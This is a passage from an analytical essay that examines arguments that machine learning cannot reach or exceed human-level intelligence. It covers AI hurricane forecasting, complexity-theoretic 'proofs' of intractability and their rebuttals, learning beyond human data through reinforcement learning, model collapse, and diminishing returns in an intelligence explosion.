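Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that in 2026, up to 6 September, DeepMind's model again predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast and every other publicly available model. The comparison covered the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. A month later, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The National Hurricane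 Center kept its forecast close to DeepMind's, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Isaias came ashore near Destin in the Panhandle as a Category 2 storm.

The model still did better on some storms than on others in 2025, and an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was excellent at predicting tracks that year but showed no skill at predicting storm intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told the news agency AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists still have to weigh them against each other. He added that physics-based models had built the baseline on which the AI models trained, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still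 call the shots* (2026). The AI therefore depends partly on physical equations that it does not itself use. Official forecasters also see the model's output, so comparing its forecasts with theirs does not compare a machine with unaided humans.

Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one needs a full mathematical model of a complex system to deal with it. A miss of 165 nautical miles (about 300 kilometres) shows that the model is partial, but it is good enough to help decide which towns to warn. It also handled a change in conditions. Isaias was the latest first Atlantic hurricane of any season on record, in a year with an exceptionally strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that alters weather around the world. One storm proves little, but if training data could never prepare a system for a changing world, one might have expected the model to fail here.

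Landgrebe and Smith can accept all these results, because forecasting storms is a narrow task. A forecast concerns a few quantities, such as position and wind speed, and the physics behind them stays the same from year to year. Someone looking after a stranger's children faces many more kinds of surprise. So the hurricane results count against the general claim that learned models fail on complex systems, but they don't show that a single machine could handle everything a person can.

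### Responding without preparation

The argument puts AI below humans only if the limit on machines does not apply to human brains. Landgrebe and Smith say that it does not. In their view, nobody can model complex, non-ergodic processes mathematically, but the human brain can respond adequately to them "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence.

Taken literally, that is false. A newborn can't respond adequately to much, and an adult has decades of experience as well as whatever natural selection built into her brain. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators because people don't reliably handle them well the first time. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean that people can handle a situation without preparing for that particular situation. This is true and impressive, but machines can sometimes do it too, as did the robots that tidied kitchens in homes absent from their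 training data.

The standard for an adequate response is also unclear. Simon asks whether individuals really cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes. They don't do as well as someone with an adequate and synoptic model would, so by that standard they don't cope. They do get by on rough and often mistaken approximations, but if that counts as coping, then approximations are enough, and computers can run them. He adds that computer models are arguably the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

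When Simon put a version of this dilemma to Landgrebe and Smith elsewhere, they agreed that the argument he was attacking had a flaw, but said the argument was his and not theirs. They suggested repairing it by no longer treating the brain as a kind of computer. The difficulty remains, because even if the brain is nothing like a computer, its responses to a hurricane are only approximately right, and a machine would need to do no better to equal it.

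Rapaport finds the same double standard in what the book says about self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith want the cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which is unattainable where complex systems are involved. Human drivers don't have it either. Rapaport suggests comparing how many serious accidents each kind of driver causes.

Coping with a complex system often doesn't require predicting it. A thermostat can't forecast the weather, but it keeps a room warm by measuring the temperature and correcting it. People do something similar, though far more sophisticated, when they see from a listener's face that a remark has gone down badly and rephrase it. These corrections work only because the world has some regularity. A heater warms a room today as it did yesterday, and a frown usually means what it meant last week. If complex systems had no such patterns, brains would be as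 helpless as machines, so Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no machine could learn some of the patterns people rely on. The world's complexity isn't enough to establish this, because people and machines face the same world.

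## The argument that learning human-level behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that machines cannot feasibly learn to act as people do. Such a proof would supply what Landgrebe and Smith's argument lacks. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they allow that a program with human abilities could exist. But they argue that finding it by learning from human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time or data. The Dutch-language IT publication Computable wrote that there would never be enough computing power to create AGI by machine learning.

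### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples that pair a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A string of *n* binary digits describes each situation, and a shorter string describes each behaviour. A probability distribution, *D*, determines how often each pair appears.

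The task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that picks human-like behaviours slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

A(s) is what the program does in situation *s*, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in that situation. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and four of them are human-like, a random choice is right about 0.4% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat that by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 over some fixed power of *n*. A margin of 1/n² is acceptable (one in 10,000 for 100 digits), but 1/2ⁿ is too small (about one in 10³⁰). Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is not too small in the same sense.

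Real engineers have messy data and aim much higher. If even Ingenia's task is intractable, theirs would seem to be hopeless.

### How the proof works

The difficulty comes from a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of *n*-digit strings, each labelled yes or no, and a size limit *k*. The problem guarantees that either some fast program no longer than *k* labels every string correctly, or no program within that limit, however slow, does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true.

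Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they differ almost as much as possible. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Sudoku is an example, since checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. P is the class of problems that are easy to solve. Quanta Magazine (2023) explains that if P = NP, some algorithm could easily solve enormous sudokus, break state-of-the-art encryption and automate the proofs of theorems. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists, so they regard NP-hard problems as intractable.

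A reduction transfers difficulty from one problem to another. For example, anyone who can multiply any two numbers quickly can also square a number quickly, by entering it twice. If squaring were slow, multiplication would have to be slow too. Van Rooij and colleagues reduce Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning in the same way. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method, *M*:

1. Give *M* the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
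2. Run *M* many times, so that it produces many programs.
3. Test each program on fresh examples. With 40,000 of them, it is easy to tell a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right half the time.
4. If the best program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, *M* will almost certainly produce something better than chance in at least one run. If no program of that length beats chance, *M* can't produce one. So the procedure nearly always gives the right answer, and it is fast if *M* is fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so *M* cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

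They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations and unable to meet even Ingenia's low standard. They apply the same conclusion to individual capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. In their view, anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. That makes the conclusion hard to check, since they can attribute any apparent success to a weak test.

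### Guerzhoy's refutation

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024; journal version 2026) argues that the proof fails. Guerzhoy first shows that it must contain an error. None of its steps depends on the examples being about people, so the same steps would "prove" that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, is intractable, even though a neural network learned to do this in 2012.

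Guerzhoy adds a task that is certainly tractable, in case someone replies that the engineers solved an intractable problem by luck. The task is to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a learner only has to find one cut-off. The proof would imply that learning this is impossible too.

The mistake is that the argument changes the meaning of *D*. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the formal proof it can be any distribution from which a fast program can draw examples. Step 1 may therefore give *M* examples unrelated to human behaviour, and a method that learns human behaviour well may fail on them. Similarly, a device that can only multiply by ten can't help with squaring, so it could be fast even if squaring were slow.

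The theorem is true if Ingenia's method has to work for every distribution of this kind, but then it shows only that some rules are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. A version in which the method has to work only for human behaviour would be relevant to AGI, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved that version.

Guerzhoy compares this to SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be true together. SAT is NP-hard in general but easy when no condition has more than two parts. A condition such as "A or B" means that B must be true if A is false, so a program can follow the consequences of each choice and look for a contradiction. NP-hardness describes the worst cases, so it doesn't show that any particular list or distribution is hard.

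Van Rooij and colleagues also say that the real task is at least as hard as Ingenia's, because Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Perfect data and a low standard do make Ingenia's task easier than the real one. But Ingenia's method must also work for arbitrary distributions, which makes the task harder, and they don't show that Ingenia's task is easier overall.

### The limit on program size

The hard cases differ from real machine learning in another way. When a perfect program exists in Hirahara's proof, it follows a simple kind of rule, such as "answer yes if an odd number of the digits in positions 2, 5 and 9 are 1s". Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can easily find a rule that fits the examples. It is hard to decide whether a program within the size limit can express the rule.

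Writing out such a rule takes only about *n* digits, one for each position to show whether it counts. In the hard cases the limit must therefore be lower than roughly *n*, or elimination would solve them. Today's AI models have far more room than that. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, puts the leading ones at about a trillion parameters for inputs of about a million tokens (short pieces of text), or about a million parameters per token.

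Even a very large program may be unable to learn some rules. Computer scientists have long known that if secure cryptography is possible, some rules are too hard to learn whatever form the learner's answer takes. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives a similar result from NP-hardness for learners limited to close to the minimum number of examples. A proof without the size limit could therefore still rule out a learner that succeeds on every distribution, but engineers don't need such a learner.

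### Possible replies

*D* is not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate the examples, and van Rooij has suggested that this restriction matters. Guerzhoy replies that it still admits many distributions that nobody has found in human behaviour. For example, a program can quickly generate the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to recover it.

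A better reply might be that human behaviour includes cases this hard, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that this fixes the proof. People's working memory is small, so they write down intermediate steps, and data that includes those steps may be much easier to learn from. The algorithms people use may also be close to ones already written as computer code, which a learner could study.

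Some human behaviour is unpredictable. If Anna encrypts a letter with a one-time pad, which shifts each character by a random amount from a secret list, no machine can learn to predict the result without the list. Neither can another person, so the example fails the human-relative test. Fortnow proves a related limit for text from a cryptographic random-number generator, whose output no fast program can tell from coin tosses. An efficient model that fits this text at least as well as coin tosses do must itself be almost indistinguishable from coin tosses, but people can't find the hidden pattern either.

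Guest and van Rooij also object to treating AI as a substitute for a theory of the mind. An article from Radboud University presents their case by comparing AI to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood what caused them. This may be a good reason not to treat a language model as an explanation of thought, but it doesn't repair the proof, and the tables were still useful to sailors who didn't understand the tides.

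### No free lunch

Another group of results, the no-free-lunch theorems, can look like a limit on all learning. David Wolpert published the best-known version in 1996.

There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, or about 10³⁰⁸, that assign yes or no to each string. Suppose a learner has seen the right answers for 1,000 strings. The other 24 could have any answers, so 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million, fit everything it has seen. For any unseen string, exactly half of these rules give the answer yes, so either answer is correct for half of them. Averaged over these rules, a learner gets 12 of the 24 unseen strings right, the same as a coin toss, whether it follows the patterns it has seen or always bets against them.

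This average gives every rule the same weight, and almost all the rules are tables with no pattern, as if filled in by coin tosses. Programs of up to 100 binary digits can express fewer than 2¹⁰¹ rules, which is less than one in 2⁹²³ of the total. Success on all of those rules would hardly change the average.

Now suppose the answer depends on only one of the ten digits, and the learner's inductive bias leads it to consider only rules of this kind. There are 20 such rules, because the answer can be yes when a given digit is 1 or when it is 0. Each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules. After ten examples, there is an over 98% chance that only the true rule remains, in which case the learner will get the other 1,014 strings right.

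The same learner would do terribly if the true rule matched those ten examples but gave the opposite answer for every other string. The theorem relies on every rule having a counterpart that reverses the unseen answers. But it doesn't imply that the world is as likely to follow one as the other. If both were equally likely, bread that has fed people for thousands of years would be as likely to poison them tomorrow as to feed them.

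Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, warns against confusing "no algorithm is universally best" with "no better algorithm exists for my problem". Convolutional networks, the kind used to classify ImageNet, illustrate the difference. They apply the same pattern detectors across an image, so a network that has learned to recognise an ear in one corner can recognise it in another. This bias helps with photographs, where objects can appear anywhere, but it would be useless if an object's position determined what it was.

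The no-free-lunch theorems apply to brains as well as machines, so brains also depend on suitable biases. *Engineering a less artificial intelligence* argues that brains generalise better to new situations because they have biases that artificial networks lack. That may be an advantage, but the theorems don't show that it has to last.

### Children and evolution

The Ingenia Theorem is hard to read as a claim about human behaviour, because children learn that behaviour. A child learns to act like the people around her from a couple of decades of examples. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, her brain is a computer that learns human-like behaviour in a feasible time. They could reply that she is born with much of what she needs, which is surely true, but then the learning is feasible for a system with the right inductive bias. The question becomes how hard it is to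 find that bias, given that evolution found it.

Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process can tractably produce human-level minds, then either evolution produced them by an astronomically unlikely chance or P = NP.

A sceptic who chose the second option could no longer say that AI-by-Learning is intractable. Checking whether a short program fits a set of examples is easy, so if P = NP, finding such a program would be easy too. Hirahara notes that this kind of search is roughly equivalent to learning.

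The luck explanation is consistent, since a selection effect could hide even enormous luck from us, but it is hard to accept. If 10⁴⁰ organisms had each tried a different design, they would have covered every combination of only about 133 yes-or-no choices, and the human genome has about three billion letters. So evolution can't have produced us by trying designs at random. If the small changes it accumulated were useful on their own, the problem had a structure that made it much easier than the worst case.

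However, Guerzhoy's two options don't quite cover every possibility. "Intractable" describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, whereas evolution only had to solve the problem at one size to produce human minds. A brute-force search for a group of numbers that adds up to zero is feasible with 60 numbers but hopeless with 100. Similarly, producing minds might be intractable in general even though evolution had just enough resources to produce human ones. Engineers might then lack the resources to repeat the search. But this would also weaken the sceptic's case, because she could no longer infer impossibility at the human level directly from general intractability.

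The dilemma also assumes that evolution had no source of computing power that ordinary computers lack. Even if it had one, engineers might be able to use it too.

Van Rooij and colleagues could object that evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, so it never solved Ingenia's problem. This objection is fair if their claim is only about learning from human data, but it doesn't defend their broader conclusion that remaking human-level minds by computation is infeasible. They also allow Ingenia to use any method, which would include simulating evolution.

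A method can also be useful without solving every case of a problem. Computational Complexity's blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes "Optiland", a world in which AI and other advances bring most of the benefits of P = NP while cryptography remains secure. Fortnow thinks machine learning can do this partly because it doesn't have to be completely accurate. A learning system can give probabilities when it can't find the exact answer, as people do.

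### What a valid proof would need

A valid proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Without one, nobody can prove that a hard problem reduces to learning that behaviour, although Guerzhoy allows that one might check this by experiment. The reduction would also have to turn every instance of the hard problem into examples of things people really do, such as holding a conversation or playing chess. Otherwise, a machine that had learned from people could not solve the hard problem.

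The proof might instead apply to only part of human behaviour, but that part would have to be important. Hiding a secret key from the learner easily makes learning impossible, but this is irrelevant to whether a machine could become a good doctor.

A proof that human-level behaviour is intractable to learn would have to cover every inductive bias that engineers could feasibly give a machine, including biases that suit human behaviour. Yet it couldn't rule out learning by children, who do learn to behave like people. So it would have to identify something that evolution put into brains and that no engineer could discover or copy. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that such a proof is impossible, or that human behaviour is learnable.

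Even then, the proof would need actual numbers as well as a rate of growth. If the computation required doubles with every extra digit, it is infeasible for situations described by 200 digits. If it doubles with every extra thousand digits, the growth is still exponential, but at 20,000 digits the computation has increased only about a millionfold.

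## Whether a system trained on human data can exceed humans

A machine that learned to act as people do might still be unable to outdo them, because a language model learns by predicting text that people wrote. The argument is short:

1. A system that learns from human data learns to imitate humans.
2. An imitator can at best equal what it imitates.
3. So a system that learns from human data can at best equal humans.

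If a system that learns by imitating humans cannot surpass them, AGI would still be possible but superintelligence would not. Such a limit is plausible when one pupil copies one teacher, but a language model learns from millions of people at once. Imitation is also only the first stage of training, since developers now go on to train models on tasks where a computer can check the result.

### Learning from a crowd

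Suppose 11 experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority answer is then right about 92% of the time. A model trained on all their answers learns what share of the experts chose each answer. If it answers at random in those proportions, it is right 70% of the time. If it always gives the most common answer, it is right about 92% of the time, which is better than any of the experts.

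Engineers use a setting called temperature to control how a model chooses among possible answers. At temperature 1 the model picks each answer with the probability it learned in training, and near 0 it almost always picks the likeliest. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that at temperature 1 a model's expected score can't exceed the best expert's if every expert is equally likely to answer each question, because the model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores. At low temperatures the model in effect takes a majority vote of the experts, and the proof no longer applies.

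Researchers used chess to test whether a model can outperform the people it learns from. They trained small models to predict the next character in written records of online games, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. Three models learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature near 0, where a model almost always picks the character it rates most likely, the 1000 and 1300 models reached ratings of around 1500, higher than any player they had learned from.

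The third model did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players blunder in different ways, so their blunders cancel out, while stronger players agree more, even when they are wrong. In common positions, the stronger players' moves did vary less. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

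Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the idea to written facts. They simulated 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of a set of invented facts, and a model trained on what these experts wrote answered over 80% of questions correctly. The right answer doesn't have to come from a majority of the experts, because if 20 give it and the other 80 are spread across 40 wrong answers, it is still by far the most common.

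Taking the majority answer fails when most people share a misconception. A model may still learn the right answer if people write mainly about what they know, as lawyers do about law. It may also combine facts known to different experts. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where the founder was born, a model trained on both experts' writing might work out the founder's birthplace from the company's name.

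Training a model to imitate humans doesn't by itself keep it from surpassing individual humans. A model with a good lawyer's knowledge of law and a good doctor's knowledge of medicine has broader knowledge than any one person. But combining people's knowledge, or taking a majority vote among their answers, gives much less reason to expect abilities that no group of people has.

### Learning from results

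In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training makes those that earned a reward more likely. No teacher has to demonstrate the best action, as long as something can score the outcome.

The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017. It started with random moves and played millions of games against itself, with the rules determining who won. After three days it beat the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. It had seen no human games, so the argument that a system can't exceed the humans it imitates doesn't apply to it.

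Developers now use a similar method on language models, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one by comparing the answer with the known solution or running the code. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. Each of these scores 1 and the others score 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A common method subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the right attempts +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

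If all eight attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. AlphaGo Zero avoided this because one side wins every game of Go, even when both play badly.

### New ability or better use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them more reliable at what they could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail in a single attempt, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

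Reinforcement learning improved the models' scores when they had one attempt at each problem, but the original "base" models overtook the trained ones when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the one-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The trained models were more consistent but lost some solutions that the base models occasionally found. By contrast, training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model did expand the range of problems it could solve.

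*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives similar evidence from 29 school mathematics problems that a model solved only after reinforcement learning. When allowed up to 64 attempts, the base model also solved all 29. However, longer training modestly improved reasoning.

One objection is that a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, especially with hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that reinforcement learning then helped however many attempts the model was allowed. But lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. They saw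 the same pattern in programming, where a guess will rarely pass every test.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, provides more direct evidence for new abilities. They first taught a model to apply individual functions to strings of characters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined those functions. The model learned combinations it had never seen, including longer ones than it had practised. This skill also carried over to a different task whose basic skills the model already had. Training on the same data by next-token prediction produced neither result. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target also solved larger puzzles, using arrangements they had not seen in training.

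Inventing a new strategy is harder than combining known skills, and the results are less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved single skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new approach. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. After reinforcement learning, the version taught both methods learned when to use each and got at least 95% right. The versions taught only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60%, and none discovered the other method.

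In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these findings, which is that reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to build on. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings, one that moves the first digit to the end and one that adds three to the first digit. Doing both in turn changes 12345 to 23451 and then to 53451. One model performed each operation perfectly but never solved a test problem that combined them, even in 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning didn't help it. After 100 worked examples of combinations, it solved 6% of the problems at the first attempt and 18% within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to 45% and 48%. It also improved a different model without any worked examples, because that model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems by chance.

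Developers can give a model its first successes on problems at the edge of its ability. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identified such problems, gave the model worked solutions to about 20 of them, and continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, whereas reinforcement learning alone had lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the worked solutions came from a teacher, so this doesn't show that a model can extend its range without help.

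Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit they found is set by the base model, not necessarily by human ability. A base model might produce, once in 10,000 attempts, a proof that no mathematician has found, and a proof checker would identify it. Reinforcement learning could then make such proofs more common. The experiments also used models of at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Some of those larger systems have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove.

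### Model collapse

A model can get worse if it is trained on unchecked text that it or another model wrote. Suppose an event, such as a rare word or an unusual symptom, has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 cases will miss it about 37% of the time, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A model that exactly copies the frequencies in that sample will never produce the event, and neither will any later model trained only on its output. If the event survives, it can still be lost in a later generation. With a new sample of 1,000 each time, the chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten. A real network may still give an event it has never seen some small probability, so the loss is less abrupt, but the tendency is the same.

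In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this loss of variety and accuracy, called model collapse, in language models. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next one on its output, and so on. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that errors stopped growing if each generation's output was added to the earlier data instead of replacing it.

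A simple formula shows why real data makes such a difference. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, describe each new model as a mixture,

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ,

where P is the real distribution, Qₜ is the current model's, and αₜ is the share of real data. If that share is always 10%, the gap between the model and reality shrinks by a tenth each time, and after 22 generations less than a tenth of it remains. The share can even dwindle towards zero, as long as it does so slowly. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap eventually disappears, but with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of it remains forever. This calculation leaves out sampling error, which the samples must be large enough to keep small.

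Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in 2024 that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, according to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. This gives developers a reason to filter what they collect from the web, where more and more of the text comes from AI. The finding doesn't apply in the same way to synthetic data that has passed an independent test, such as a computer-checked proof.

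### Why a loop needs an outside check

Even without sampling errors, a model that only copies its predecessor makes no progress. If a new model R learns from the output of a model Q, its average prediction error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

The first term measures how unpredictable Q's output is, which R can't change. The second measures how much R differs from Q and is zero only when they are identical. Perfect training therefore makes R an exact copy of Q. Zenil and colleagues conclude that repeated training of this kind can't by itself produce an intelligence explosion, because nothing in the process determines which changes would be improvements.

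A model can improve a little by training on the answer it gives most often. If it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, this training may soon make it right every time. But if it starts out right only 30% of the time, the same training will make it wrong every time. Once all its answers agree, the training has no further effect. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reviews evidence that fits this pattern, in which models that revise their own work soon stop improving, and sometimes get worse, unless they receive outside feedback.

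A second model used to check the first will miss some of its mistakes if both have the same weaknesses. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models on predicting sequences of digits and found that models from the same family tended to depart from the correct patterns in similar ways. The correlation was 0.47 within families and 0.29 between them, though the researchers describe this result as exploratory.

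The check doesn't have to come from a person. AlphaGo Zero produced all its own games, but the rules of Go determined who won. Similarly, a proof checker can reject an invalid proof however confident the model is, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Zenil and colleagues accept that such loops can produce real improvement. They say an AI would also need to build and test explicit models of the world, such as programs or equations. They describe this as a requirement for self-improvement rather than a ceiling, since they allow that a neural network could do it and name the recent models Fable and Astra as steps in that direction.

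### The data-processing inequality

A theorem of information theory can seem to set a stricter limit. The data-processing inequality concerns a chain X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y. It says that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose Anna sees a coin land through thick fog and reports the right side 90% of the time. Someone who hears only her report can't do better than 90%, however cleverly he analyses it. In the same way, if X is the world, Y is everything people have written and Z is a model trained on that text, the model can't contain more information about the world than the text does.

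This limit is high, since nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of what people have written. The theorem also doesn't limit what a system can work out from the information it has. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, but most people would need some time to find that they are 89 and 97. The axioms of arithmetic also contain all the information needed to prove any theorem that follows from them, so a machine can prove theorems new to mathematics without learning anything more about the world.

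Proof checkers and program tests help a system by showing which of its many candidate answers are right. Experiments add information that the text never contained. The world then affects the system by a route other than the text, so the data processing inequality no longer limits the system to what people wrote. The inequality also applies to humans, so it doesn't set a limit specific to AI. A physicist can't get more information from old measurements than they contain, and she too needs new measurements to get more than that.

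### Scarce text and slow feedback

Developers may still run short of human text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. People keep writing, but too slowly for training sets to grow at the same rate.

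The limited stock of human text constrains one way of improving AI, which is to train it on more text. By age 13, a child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, less than a millionth of that stock. Her other senses and inborn biases help her, but a system that learned even a fraction as efficiently would need far less text than today's models. Problems with checkable answers are another source of training data, and a computer can generate as many of them as it has time to solve.

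Feedback is harder to get in other fields. A test of a short program may take a second, whereas a drug trial can take years and cost millions of dollars. A government can try an economic policy only once in the same circumstances. Zenil and colleagues point out that scientists often have to decide what to measure and invent the test before they can learn anything. AI is therefore likely to improve more slowly at medicine or politics than at programming. But human experts have to wait for the same trials, and an AI could study the results of all of them.

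The argument from imitation is strongest where the only feedback is human opinion. If readers score a model's essays, training will favour what readers like, and they may not reward an insight they fail to recognise. But people can often recognise work they couldn't have produced. Someone who could never write a great novel may still be able to tell a great one from a mediocre one, so a model trained on readers' judgements could come to write better than any of them.

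## Diminishing returns when AI improves AI

An AI that equals people at every intellectual task could also take over the work of improving AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

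Good's premises don't specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. In a 2010 essay, David Chalmers proposed the stronger premise that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this premise, if people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself. After 25 generations, the machines would be more than ten times as intelligent as people, assuming intelligence can be measured on a scale where such ratios make sense.

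Chalmers considered the objection that the gains might shrink. He replied that small differences in ability can have large effects, and he compared Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing important. This is only one example, and other people were capable of reaching Turing's central idea, since Church arrived at an equivalent definition of computability in the same year.

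Shrinking gains don't always add up to a ceiling. If successive generations gain 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. If they gain 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation number), intelligence grows without limit, although a million generations bring only about a fourfold increase. Growth that slow may be no different from a ceiling in practice, but an argument that diminishing returns create an actual ceiling needs evidence of how fast the returns diminish.

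### Three objections to an explosion

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain that grows up outside society achieves little, because most of what makes people capable lies in the language, books and tools of their civilisation. So improving a single brain, biological or artificial, would soon stop helping. He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments, which lead to more discoveries. Yet the number of scientists has grown exponentially while progress, in his view, has been roughly steady.

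The point about surroundings is a good objection to a single isolated AI becoming far more intelligent, but a weaker one to systems that can read what civilisation has written, use its tools and work in large numbers. The point about science is more serious, but it concerns how fast AI improves, and steady progress would still take AI past the human level eventually.

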